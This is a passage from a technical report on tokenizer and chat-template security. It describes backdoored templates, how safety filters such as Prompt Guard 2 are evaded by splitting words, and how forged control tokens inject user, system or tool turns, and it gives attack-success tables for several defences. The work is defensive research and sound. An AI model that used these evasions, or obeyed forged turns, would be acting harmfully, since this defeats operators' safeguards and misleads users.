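Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, seems able to catch backdoors planted by careless attackers, although it offers no guarantee against careful ones. Düzgün's scan, which ran no templates, found five real cases. Fogel and colleagues say static analysis cannot detect these backdoors because the harm lies in the meaning of the text. That claim is too strong, since they also propose a scanner that looks for suspicious combinations of template commands and wording, and they say it would have caught both of the altered models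 they used.

### Templates that carry protective instructions

Because a template can add text that users cannot remove, an operator could also use one to enforce safety rules. Fogel and colleagues wrote a protective template that removes fake role markers from the user's message and labels the rest as untrusted. They tested it on one model from each of the seven families, using 100 prompts meant to make a model break its rules and 100 harmless questions.

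| Setup | Average refusal of malicious prompts |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 61% |
| Safety-oriented system prompt | 67% |
| Protective template | 69% |
| Both | 73% |

The models refused almost none of the harmless questions. Results were less even across models than the averages suggest. The template alone made no difference to Mistral, and Llama refused fewer malicious prompts with both protections than with either one alone. With 100 prompts per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

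The protective template defends against hostile users, but anyone who repackages the model can delete its protections as easily as they could add a backdoor. Protective templates also make inspection harder. A simple comparison with the original developer's template flags an operator's safety rules as well as an attacker's instructions, so someone has to read the differences to tell which they are.

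## Safety filters that read text differently from the model

A protective template works only if the model follows it, so many operators also run a safety filter, a separate program that checks each message before the model receives it. The filter is often a small language model trained to sort text into categories such as benign and malicious. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes two such filters, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, both based on Microsoft's DeBERTa models. The chatbot they protect may be hundreds of times larger and come from another developer. The filter and the chatbot each have their own tokenizer, so they can split the same message into quite different token sequences.

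### Where the two can diverge

A safety filter and the model it protects can first differ in how they normalize text. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) read Prompt Guard 2's `tokenizer.json` and found that its normalizer applies NFKC and deletes every space. Qwen's normalizer applies only NFC and keeps the spaces.

Filters and models can also split text into tokens differently. Prompt Guard 2 uses the Unigram algorithm, whereas most open chat models use BPE. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared DeBERTa's tokenizer with that of Llama Guard, a filter based on Meta's Llama models. On 100 random sequences, Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens on average (about 35 instead of 20). The gap is probably smaller for ordinary prose, which tokenizers encode more efficiently than random sequences.

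Control tokens can also cause a mismatch. If a user types the marker that opens a system turn, the filter's tokenizer may treat it as ordinary characters while the model's tokenizer turns it into a control ID. Some text also arrives after the filter has run, including anything the chat template adds. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again.

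Different tokenizers can also help defenders. *Online Shift Detection* found that attacks tuned to one classifier transferred poorly to a classifier from another family, and that disagreement between their scores could reveal an attack on one of them. The paper suggests the token mismatch as a possible reason but does not test this.

### Classifiers that miss content because of word splitting

In June 2025, HiddenLayer reported that some classifiers miss harmful text because of how their tokenizers split words. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) tested filters for prompt injection, toxic language and spam. Small changes to the text led some filters to classify it as harmless, even though a chatbot or human reader could still understand it.

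A classifier learns to associate certain tokens with attacks, so it may not recognise a suspicious word that has been split into unfamiliar pieces. Filters based on BERT and DistilBERT, which use the WordPiece algorithm, were vulnerable, as were those based on RoBERTa, which uses BPE. Filters based on DeBERTa versions 2 and 3 were not. Their Unigram tokenizers, which compare the probabilities of different ways to split a word, kept the important words whole in these tests.

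Evans and colleagues recommend choosing a filter with a Unigram tokenizer. The accompanying paper, *TokenBreak* (2025), tested a change to the tokenization step for operators who want to keep a vulnerable filter. The change required no retraining and reduced the average miss rate from 33.09% to 12.63%.

The advice to choose Unigram is too broad, because Unigram protected filters against the changes that HiddenLayer tested but not against every change. Nine days before HiddenLayer's post, Chester had shown that Prompt Guard 2, a DeBERTa filter with a Unigram tokenizer, could also misjudge malicious prompts because of how the tokenizer split them.

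Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. On Meta's private benchmark, the 86-million-parameter version detected 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. But Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective, so the result does not show whether the modified tokenizer helped. Meta warns in the documentation that attackers may find ways around the filter.

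*Broken-Token* (2025) uses the tokenizer to detect disguised text. BPE usually breaks such text into many short tokens, so the method flags messages with unusually few characters per token. This adds little computation because the software has to tokenize the message anyway. However, a threshold chosen for English could flag ordinary messages in languages that the tokenizer breaks into shorter pieces.

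### How typed text becomes a control token

Server software usually searches a prompt for control tokens after the template has inserted the user's message, so it cannot distinguish the template's control tokens from identical text typed by the user. Anyone who can put text into the prompt, directly or through a web page that the model reads, can therefore forge the start of a new turn.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of special-token attacks to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command because the program has mixed data with instructions. In Willison's example, the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini turns the typed marker for an assistant turn into a single control token, ID 32001. With the `split_special_tokens` option, it turns the same characters into six ordinary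 tokens.

OpenAI's tiktoken library is stricter: its main encoding function raises an error by default if the text contains a control token, according to the source code on the package host Gemfury. This prevents accidental forgery, but a harmless document that mentions one also causes an error unless the developer handles that case. Mistral's *Control Tokens* lists resistance to prompt injection as a benefit of control tokens, which depends on users being unable to produce them by typing.

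Forged tokens can also crash the server. *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, Black Hat Europe 2025) demonstrated crashes in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Ollama with text-only requests. The text contained reserved markers for images or videos, and the software looked for data that nobody had sent. One server may handle hundreds of users, so one person could interrupt service for all of them. The researchers also searched for ways to read or alter other users' conversations but found none.

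Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the vLLM project fixed the problem, but the developers of SGLang, Ollama and two other programs had not replied by the time of the talk. The *vLLM* entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists versions from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues estimate that almost no open models have the built-in protection switched on, and note that serving software may fail to start when it is on.

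### An audit of 256 tokenizers

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) examined the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They kept the 256 that had a chat template, used control tokens, and loaded without running code from the repository. In all 256, text in a user message could produce a control ID. This could also happen through the standard template function in 99.6% of the tokenizers, although Willison had hoped that function would prevent it.

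With the `split_special_tokens` option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable. The option affects only tokens marked as special in the model's files, and 56.2% of the models have at least one unmarked control token. The tokens most often left unmarked are those around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on. The option protected all 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI but left 85% of Qwen's and 72% of DeepSeek's vulnerable.

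### How Nameless Tokenization works

Yang and colleagues' method keeps the control tokens in the vocabulary but prevents typed text from ever being converted to those tokens' IDs. It changes only the software that converts text to IDs, so the model needs no further training.

1. The software makes a second copy of the tokenizer for message text. It empties the copy's table of added tokens, which the tokenizer would otherwise search before applying BPE, and removes the component that adds start and end markers. The ordinary vocabulary and merge rules stay the same.
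2. It runs the chat template with placeholders instead of the users' messages. Any control markers in the result must therefore come from the template, and the software writes their IDs directly.
3. It puts the messages back and sends all text between the control markers to the second tokenizer. It keeps each stretch as long as possible, because tokenizing the pieces separately could change the tokens where they meet.

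Let *E* be the encoder for message text and *C* the set of control IDs. Nameless Tokenization guarantees that *E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*, so no message can produce a control ID. In the researchers' test of 16,415 variations of control markers, 27.3% produced a control ID with no defence, 5.1% did with the `split_special_tokens` option, and none did with Nameless Tokenization.

The guarantee does not cover callers who send token IDs instead of text. It also depends on a trustworthy template, so it does not protect against one that an attacker has altered.

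### Attack success with four defences

The researchers compared their method with three ways of cleaning messages before tokenization. Stripping deletes control markers, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping replaces their characters with wider look-alikes. They tested five open models on 296 items involving sentiment, logical inference and reading comprehension. Each attack added the same instruction to output a certain code and varied only the text introducing it. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction.

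| Introduction to the instruction | No defence | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Imitation markers that produce no control ID | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

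A forged user turn succeeded almost as often without its control IDs as with them. Its appearance as text accounted for 30.4 percentage points of its success and the IDs for 7.1. In a second test with a differently worded instruction, the IDs made no difference on average. Blocking control IDs therefore does little if the model readily follows instructions in ordinary text.

Forged system turns succeeded more often under all four defences than with none, and most often under Nameless Tokenization. Real control IDs put the instruction in a separate turn, whereas without them it stays inside the user message that the model is answering. The effect varied widely by model, with success rising from 26% to 91% on Llama 3.1 8B but falling from 100% to 71% on Qwen3.8-27B.

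Nameless Tokenization worked best against forged tool results. But only two of the five models had a template for tool results, and almost all of the improvement came from Qwen, where the attack success rate fell from 66% to 15%.

The researchers then added a sentence to the system message telling the models to treat the user's message as data. On Llama, this reduced the success rate of a plain instruction to 4%, but a forged user turn still worked 98% of the time. The forged turn's success rate fell to 50% with Nameless Tokenization, 45% with stripping and 24% with masking. On Ministral 3 8B, a forged turn succeeded 99% of the time with no defence, 23% with Nameless Tokenization and less than 1% with stripping. Control IDs can therefore defeat a defensive instruction, and deleting the markers can work better than making them harmless.

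### The cost to legitimate text

None of the methods changed the tokens in prompts without control markers, and average accuracy on those prompts stayed between 88.6% and 89.1%. The methods differ when a user has a good reason to include a marker, for example in a server log or the source code of a chat application.

To measure this cost, Yang and colleagues asked the models to copy passages containing control markers, identify the first marker, count the markers, or replace them. Average accuracy was 59.9% with Nameless Tokenization, 24.1% with escaping, 23.0% with masking and 2.2% with stripping. Accuracy with no defence was 8.5%, partly because a model that copies a marker may output the control token that ends its answer. The passages were artificial, and the test does not measure how often real users need such text.

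The researchers conclude that Nameless Tokenization should be the default. That is a good default for coding agents, which handle tool results and may have to edit files that contain markers. A customer-service chatbot has little need for such text, and stripping the markers would protect it better against forged user turns.

Training a model to separate instructions from data can give stronger protection. One such method, ASIDE, reduced the success rate of every tested attack to 0.3% or less, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower than that of a comparable model without it. Another method lowered accuracy by only about one point. Adding Nameless Tokenization to the model trained with this second method reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26% to 2% but raised that of forged system turns from 21% to 63%, so operators need to test the combination they plan to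 use.

### Normalizing before the filter

*Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) advises operators to normalize Unicode, inspect prompts both as text and as tokens, and check the format of tool calls. Normalization can turn decorative letters back into ordinary ones, which helps a filter recognise a disguised word. The difficulty is deciding which version of the text the model should receive.

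If the filter and the model both receive the normalized text, they at least start from the same characters. But normalization can also damage the text the model receives, for example by losing exponents, breaking Python indentation or changing the meanings of Persian words. How often this would affect real conversations is unknown.

An operator can instead normalize only the filter's copy. The model then answers the original message, so code and mathematics stay intact, but the filter has approved a different text. Prompt Guard 2 shows the risk, because it deletes all spaces, which helps against one kind of disguise but also removes word boundaries and contributes to the errors that Chester found.

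A third option is to filter both versions and block the message if either looks malicious. The smaller Prompt Guard takes about 19 milliseconds per check on a data-centre GPU, so a second check would add little delay. It would probably produce more false alarms, though, since either version could trigger one.

NFKC converts wide look-alike characters back into ordinary ones, so normalizing after escaping would restore the control markers. An application that uses both steps should normalize before escaping, then check the final text.

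### What a tampered tokenizer would change

Nobody appears to have published a test of tampering with a safety filter's tokenizer. The closest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who made sentiment classifiers give wrong answers on chosen words by editing only their tokenizers. A safety filter is also a classifier, so a similar edit could probably make it miss chosen words while handling other text normally. The *TokenBreak* defence supports this inference because it substantially changed the miss rate without changing the classifiers' weights.

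If someone tampered with the chatbot's tokenizer, a separate filter would still classify the user's message correctly, but the model could then receive something else. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, 2025) found that unusual token sequences could get a request past the safety training of three models even when its text was unchanged. Chester points out that ordinary users can normally submit only text, so they cannot choose those sequences. Someone who controls the tokenizer might be able to, though no published experiment shows this.

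The size of the effect is uncertain. *Say Anything but This* (2026) found that models sometimes fail to recognise identical text when its token IDs differ. However, *Broken Tokens?* found that models were largely robust to unusual tokenizations on ordinary tasks.

Anyone who edits a model's files could weaken the protection that `split_special_tokens` provides, because it depends on which tokens those files mark as special. A missing mark would not by itself be evidence of tampering, since more than half of the models audited by Yang and colleagues already leave a control token unmarked.

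Using one tokenizer for both the filter and the model would remove some mismatches, but it would also make both depend on the same file. If an edit to that file changed "deny" to "allow", the filter would at least check the same altered message the model receives, but an edit that hid a dangerous word would hide it from both.

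## Flaws and compromises in the tokenizer libraries themselves

Checking a model's files against trusted copies does not help if the fault is in the library that reads them. These libraries also open files made by strangers, so a programming mistake can let a malformed vocabulary file do more than change the model's input. In the worst cases, whoever made the file can take control of the computer.

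### The libraries most models depend on

Five pieces of software handle text for most open models. Four are Python packages, and the table shows how often people and automated systems downloaded each one in about a month.

| Package | Developer | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokenizers | Hugging Face | 219.8 million | November 2026 |
| tiktoken | OpenAI | 212.5 million | July 2026 |
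| Transformers | Hugging Face | 149.6 million | June 2026 |
| SentencePiece | Taku Kudo, Google | 28.6 million | October 2026 |

The figures for *tokenizers*, *transformers* and *sentencepiece* come from pepy.tech, and those for *tiktoken* come from ecosyste.ms. The table omits the fifth library, llama.cpp, because people usually get it as a finished program or inside another application.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a package. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to transformers* gives the tokenizers package 93.8 million downloads a month, less than half of pepy.tech's figure. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate" because local caches hide some downloads, while mirrors and scripts that inflate the numbers add others. Automated test systems may also download the same package many times a day.

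Transformers 5.4.0 requires the tokenizers package and a regular-expression package called regex, while the template engine Jinja2 is optional, according to PyPI Stats' *transformers*. A fault in the tokenizers package therefore reaches Transformers and the packages built on it, of which ecosyste.ms' *transformers* counted 2,589 in July 2025.

Few people can publish new versions of these libraries. In 2024, Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.19.1* listed three owners for the Rust package, and ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers* shows two of them publishing releases. By contrast, 2,809 people had contributed code to Transformers by July 2025. SentencePiece is smaller; an automated DepScope profile found 11 contributors in the year to July 2026 and put the main author's share at 60%.

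### A regular-expression engine without a maintainer

The developer of Oniguruma, the tokenizers package's default engine for splitting patterns, has stopped working on it. The notice on GitHub's *Oniguruma*, where the code is now read-only, reads "This project ended on April 24, 2025." endoflife.date's *Oniguruma* lists the last release as January 1, 2025.

Sarubbo (2024) had already reported in November 2024, in *sci-libs/tokenizers-0.20.1-r1 fails to compile*, that the package would not build with a new version of the GCC compiler. Another developer traced the failure to the Rust wrapper around Oniguruma, which included an "ancient snapshot" of the engine. The following May, 414owen (2025) proposed moving to an unreleased version of the wrapper but could not say when a stable one would follow. A stable version was later released, and the manifest of tokenizers 0.23.1, by Moi and Patry,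 specifies version 6.5.1 of the wrapper, up from 6.4 in 2024. The wrapper has been updated, but the engine inside it has no maintainer.

Oniguruma is written in C, where small mistakes can corrupt memory. *ferroni 1.2.8*, a rival engine's page on Docs.rs, lists five such flaws from 2019, one of them rated 9.8 out of 10. If someone found another today, Linux distributions could patch their own copies of Oniguruma, but the patch would not reach software built with the wrapper's copy. Tokenizers also expose the engine more than many programs do, because Oniguruma runs the splitting pattern in `tokenizer.json`, which the model's publisher chooses.

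Developers can build the tokenizers package with fancy-regex, a regular-expression engine written in Rust, instead of Oniguruma. The llguidance project, which makes models' output follow a set format, switched to fancy-regex within two weeks after maintenance of Oniguruma ended, according to a GitHub record. PHP's developers have discussed retiring the functions that rely on Oniguruma, in a thread titled *Oniguruma maintenance end and future of mbregex*.

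Changing engines is also risky, because the new one has to split every text exactly as the old one did. Oniguruma is abandoned, so its behaviour no longer changes. Its character tables stay at Unicode 16.0, which suits existing models but leaves it without data for characters added later. Keeping Oniguruma for now is reasonable for a company that runs only models from publishers it trusts, but a service that loads any model its customers upload has a stronger reason to switch.

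### What NVIDIA's purchase would change

In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), NVIDIA expects it to close in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI.

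The team that founded llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, according to Willison's *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026). NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face would therefore leave one company with three of the five libraries, the site from which most people download open models, and the chips that many of those models run on. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push to strengthen NVIDIA's control over AI software and development tools.

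Most of that concentration already exists, because Hugging Face had brought the libraries and the hub together before NVIDIA made its offer. A new owner does not in itself change who can publish a release. It could pay for more security work, and NVIDIA promises to help with reliability and safety and to keep the platform open to rival hardware. In the announcement, NVIDIA does not specifically commit to maintaining the tokenizer software. The open-source licence for Tokenizers and Transformers lets anyone copy and continue them, so a neglectful owner could not shut them down, but the maintainers of a copy would have to persuade millions of users to switch.

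### Memory errors when loading a vocabulary

A vocabulary file can be dangerous to open even though it contains only text and numbers. The loading program copies each token's text into a limited block of memory. If the program miscalculates the text's length, it can overwrite whatever is stored next to the block, and an attacker can sometimes use that to run their own code.

llama.cpp had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-49847, until June 2025. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) explains that the program converted the token's length to a smaller number type before checking it. The smaller type holds values up to about 2.1 billion, and a larger length could come out negative. A negative length looks shorter than any available space, so the check passed and the program copied the token at its full size. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates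 the flaw 8.8 out of 10. It affects versions before b5662, which contains the fix.

SentencePiece had a similar problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1260* (2026), which Google issued in January, describes invalid memory access in all versions before 0.2.1, triggered by a model file "not created in the normal training procedure". According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260*, a crafted file could crash the program, leak information or possibly run code. Two of Red Hat's AI products are affected if they process untrusted model files. Red Hat dates one of its fixes to March 4, almost six weeks after the public record.

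Old versions remain in use long after a fix. In the three months to late October 2026, about 29% of the SentencePiece downloads counted by pepy.tech were of versions older than 0.2.1. Many of those copies probably load only one familiar model and are at little risk. The exposed copies are in services that convert, test or host models for other people.

Both flaws take effect as the file loads, before anyone sends the model a message. Restrictions on what an agent may do with the model's output therefore offer no protection against these flaws, though they help against malicious chat templates. Running the loading program in a container with few privileges limits the damage.

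### Code that arrives with a model

Some model packages include a chat template, which is a program that runs on the user's computer. CVE-2024-34359 let these templates run arbitrary code through a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a separate package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. Versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 ran the template from a GGUF file in an unrestricted Jinja2 engine, so the template could reach the internals of the surrounding Python program. Version 0.2.72, released in May 2024, runs templates in Jinja2's sandbox.

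A model package can also include ordinary Python files, for instance to define an unusual tokenizer. Transformers runs these only if the user consents through the `trust_remote_code` setting. But CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded a model's custom text-generation code and saved it to a local folder before checking for consent. The file stayed there even if the user refused.

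CVE-2026-80047 is much less serious than the flaw in llama-cpp-python because Transformers did not run the file without permission. But if several programs or users share the folder, the library might later find and run the saved file while loading a model that someone does trust. CERT/CC presents this as a possibility and describes no attack. AutoTokenizer did not have this flaw because it checks for consent before it downloads any Python code.

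Hugging Face was told of the problem on August 4, but when CERT/CC published the note on September 1, it had received no statement from the company and knew of no patch. CERT/CC advises users to avoid using the affected function with untrusted models and to clear the folder periodically. Version 5.9.0, available since May, is outside the affected range, but CERT/CC does not call it a fix in the note. The affected range includes seven of the eight most downloaded versions in pepy.tech's June count.

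### Patterns that exhaust the processor

Some regular expressions take a very long time to run on certain texts. Many engines, including Oniguruma, use backtracking, which means that when a match fails, they return to an earlier choice and try another. Suppose a pattern looks for groups of letters, allows any number of groups, and requires a full stop at the end. A run of *n* letters can be divided into groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and if the full stop is missing, a simple backtracking engine may try them all. For thirty letters, that is more than 500 million attempts, and each additional letter doubles the number.

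Security researchers call the resulting attack a regular expression denial of service. Anyone who can send text to a vulnerable server can keep one of its processors busy, which slows or blocks other users. The attack does not require a malicious model file.

Transformers has had several such flaws in code written for individual models. CVE-2025-1194 affected the tokenizer for GPT-NeoX-Japanese, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 4.50.0. CVE-2025-6638 affected the tokenizer for Marian, a family of translation models. The flaw was in the function that removes a language code from the text, and version 4.53.0 fixed it.

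Both faults were in Python code that only these models use, so a server running Llama or Qwen was not exposed. The patterns in `tokenizer.json` run in a different engine, but they can also be slow, and a model's publisher could write a slow one deliberately. Some engines avoid the problem by never backtracking, but they cannot run every tokenizer's pattern. Llama 3's pattern has to look ahead to leave the last space for the following word, and the standard Rust engine does not support lookahead. With any engine, operators can limit the length of requests and stop tokenization that takes too long.

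### The xz backdoor as a comparison

All of these flaws were mistakes. None of the advisories above describes a compromise, in which someone deliberately puts harmful code into a release of a tokenizer library. That is only weak evidence that no compromise has happened, since an advisory appears only after someone finds the problem. The best documented compromise of a trusted component is the backdoor in xz, a compression program included in most Linux systems.

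xz had a single volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful improvements, while other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in February and March 2024. Both contained a backdoor. Its main part was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the published release but not in the public source repository. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library, and there the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands.

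Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to xz and reported his findings to a public security mailing list on March 29, 2024. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the new versions of xz.

Tokenizer software shares some of the conditions that made this possible. SentencePiece relies heavily on one person, and Oniguruma's end leaves many projects looking for a replacement, so a stranger who offers one could gain their trust. Tokenizer projects also need test files full of strange bytes and compiled tables that nobody can read by eye, so hidden data would look normal. Developers usually install these libraries as compiled packages, and reading the public source code does not show what those packages contain. The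 manifest of tokenizers 0.23.1, for example, carries a notice that Rust's build tool generated it and that the original "will likely look very different". That difference is harmless, but it shows why reviewers expect a package to differ from its source.

The comparison is weaker for Hugging Face's own libraries because paid staff maintain them and several people review the changes, so pressuring one tired volunteer would not be enough. An attacker might do better to steal a developer's account or publishing key, which takes days instead of years. GlassWorm, the malware that hid in code-editor extensions, collected such credentials.

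An attacker who controlled a tokenizer library, like an intruder who could edit a vocabulary, could steal data instead of altering tokens, but ordinary security tools might notice the network traffic. Altering tokens would make sense for someone who wanted to influence a model's answers for a long time. Replacing a few token IDs takes no measurable time, so the change would be harder to detect from a slowdown, which is how Freund found the xz backdoor.

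New versions of Python packages also spread faster than those of Linux components. Linux distributions hold back new versions for testing, whereas a release on Python's public registry is available to everyone at once, and pepy.tech recorded 8.1 million downloads of the tokenizers package in a single day. But many users don't install the newest version. In the three months to November 2026, the most downloaded version was 0.22.2, with 31% of the total, although three newer releases were also in wide use. Staying on an old version gives others time to discover a backdoor in a new one, but it also leaves known flaws unfixed, as the SentencePiece figures show. A team can avoid most of both risks by waiting a week or two to install routine releases and installing security fixes immediately.

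## Verifying tokenizer files and tokenizer behaviour

Anyone who installs a tokenizer can check whether its files match the publisher's release and whether the software turns text into the right IDs. A tokenizer can pass either check and fail the other. The early Llama 3 conversions had a genuine vocabulary, but llama.cpp split the text with the wrong pattern. If someone swaps two words in a tokenizer's file, the tokenizer usually still gives the right IDs for text that contains neither word.

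### Hashes and pinned revisions

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, called a hash. Changing a single byte of the file produces an unrelated hash, and no publicly known method can make two different files with the same hash. A user who has the right hash for `tokenizer.json` can therefore check the whole file by computing the hash of their copy and comparing the two.

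A hash comparison is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected hash. *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3*, a download tool, compares each file's SHA-256 hash with the one in Hugging Face's repository metadata. This catches damaged downloads but not files replaced by an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account, because uploading a new file also updates the hash in the metadata.

Each change to a repository on the hub creates a new revision with its own identifier. A program that loads a model by name alone normally gets the newest revision, so its tokenizer can change between runs. Pinning means requesting a specific revision by its identifier, so later uploads have no effect.

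A change to Google's Gemma 4 shows a drawback of pinning. RyanMullins's *Upload tokenizer.json* replaced a base model's tokenizer file with one that adds a begin-of-text token by default. The file grew by only 444 bytes, to about 32 million, but its hash changed completely. Users who had pinned the earlier revision kept the old behaviour until they updated. The change reached users who followed the newest revision automatically, and some may not have noticed that their prompts now began with an extra token. The two hashes show that the file changed, but not whether someone corrected a setting or tampered with the vocabulary.

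### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly those bytes. A signature still protects users if an attacker takes over the publisher's account without getting the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, develops model-signing software that hashes the files in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template, and changing any of them makes verification fail. Signing only the weights would leave the tokenizer and chat template unprotected, and these are the easiest files to edit. NVIDIA mentions OpenSSF's work on model signing and argues that tokenizers need the same strict versioning and auditing as models.

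Signatures do not carry over to converted models. A GGUF file made from Google's release is a new file, so Google's signature cannot verify it. The user has to trust whoever converted it or convert the original themselves.

A valid signature also proves only who signed a file, so a signed file can still be harmful. A signature check would have accepted the backdoored versions of xz, because a co-maintainer published them. The account that planted a trigger in a Qwen3 template could also have signed its own files.

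Honest publishers also release faulty files. Willison, in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 came with errors in its tokenizer definition and chat template. Daniel and Michael Han found the errors and published corrected GGUF files. Anyone who accepted only files verified as Microsoft's originals would still have had a faulty tokenizer.

### What tiktoken and the hub check

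OpenAI's tiktoken library has checked the hashes of downloaded files since version 0.6.0, according to the changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*. *tiktokenx 0.1.0*, an independent version in Rust, stores an expected SHA-256 hash for each vocabulary in the package, hashes the file it downloads, and returns an error if the hashes differ. To get past this check, an attacker would have to change both the download and the package, so it is stronger than a check that gets the file and its hash from the same place.

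The hash check covers only the downloaded vocabulary. A tiktoken encoding also needs a splitting pattern and a list of control tokens, which are part of the program code. The changelog records two changes to tiktoken's regular expressions, one to make them about 20% faster and another to limit backtracking. Neither should alter the tokens, but the hash check would not detect it if one did.

Hugging Face's scanners answer neither of the two questions, because they look for malware and unsafe code.

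### llama.cpp's fingerprint

The developers of llama.cpp needed to recognise a tokenizer by its behaviour, because a GGUF file stores only the name of a splitting pattern. Their method appears in llama.cpp's *convert-hf-to-gguf-update.py*, a script from 2024:

1. The script loads a known model's original tokenizer with Hugging Face's library.
2. It encodes a fixed test text and computes the SHA-256 of the resulting list of IDs.
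3. It adds this hash, the fingerprint, to a list in the conversion program, together with the name of the matching pattern.
4. When someone converts a model, the conversion program encodes the same text with that model's tokenizer and looks up the hash. If it finds a match, it writes the name into the GGUF file. Otherwise it stops.

The test text focuses on places where splitting patterns tend to differ: runs of spaces and line breaks, joined emoji, numbers of one to eight digits, contractions with unusual capitalization, and passages in Khmer, Chinese and Bulgarian. The Khmer passage would probably expose the fault in Mistral Small 3.1, because the wrong pattern split words at combining marks, which Khmer uses for vowels.

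The list of models in llama.cpp's *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py* grew from 20 in mid-2024 to about 70 in a copy from April 2026. That copy also has 16 hashes that the developers entered directly, some of them for models they describe as "broken upstream". The Falcon-H1 series needs four entries because it uses four tokenizers. One GLM model has two hashes, and someone left a comment beside them asking why. The script does not fingerprint the SentencePiece tokenizers of Llama 2 and Gemma.

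llama.cpp's automatic test *Check Pre-Tokenizer Hashes* runs when a contributor changes either script. It regenerates the list and rejects the change if the result differs from the contributor's version. However, in this mode the script reuses existing hashes for known models instead of recomputing them. The test therefore catches missing entries but could overlook a hash that someone had altered.

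Stopping at an unknown fingerprint is safer than guessing, but it gives users a reason to bypass the check. In a 2026 forum thread, *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, a user could not convert a Qwen3.5 model after training it further. Other users suggested converting the original model with the same version of llama.cpp, then comparing the hashes of the tokenizer files and the token IDs for several short texts. One warned that adding the unknown hash by hand could produce a file that loads but tokenizes text wrongly, which would be "worse than a clean failure".

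The user added the hash by hand, labelled it as Qwen2 and reported that this fixed the problem. But by April 2026 llama.cpp's list had a separate label for Qwen3.5, so the Qwen2 label may have been wrong even though the conversion completed.

### The Llama 3 collision

On June 11, 2024, the user jim-plus reported an "apparent pre-tokenization hash collision" to llama.cpp. The conversion program had given Llama 3 8B the label `smaug-bpe` instead of `llama-bpe`. Smaug is another company's model, built on Llama 3. The project's issue list shows the report as unconfirmed.

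In *I've received a report of an issue with with loading these GGUFs*, grimjim explains that applications with an older copy of llama.cpp could not load the files because of the label. Changing the label to `llama-bpe` by hand made one of the files load.

A true collision, in which two different lists of IDs have the same SHA-256, is extremely unlikely. Another participant in that discussion offered a better explanation, that Llama 3 8B had received fixes after its release, so two versions of its tokenizer were in circulation. *Update LLaMA-3 tokenizer strategy* records a change of this kind in a repository based on Llama 3. The change replaced the post-processor, which adds start and end markers.

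The discussion of *Add Smaug 70B support to conversion* (bartowski1182, 2024), which proposed the Smaug label in May, supports this explanation. A tester then found that Llama 3's tokenizer was supposed to add a begin-of-text token and Smaug's was not, although neither model's settings specified this. The fingerprint includes that token if the tokenizer adds it. An early Llama 3 file that did not add the token would probably produce the same IDs as Smaug, so the program would choose Smaug's label.

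If so, the hash worked correctly, but its result was easy to misread. A fingerprint combines every property that affects the IDs, so it can't show whether two tokenizers differ in their splitting pattern or only in a start marker. It also covers only the test text, which contains neither "deny" nor "allow", so swapping the IDs of those two words would leave the fingerprint unchanged.

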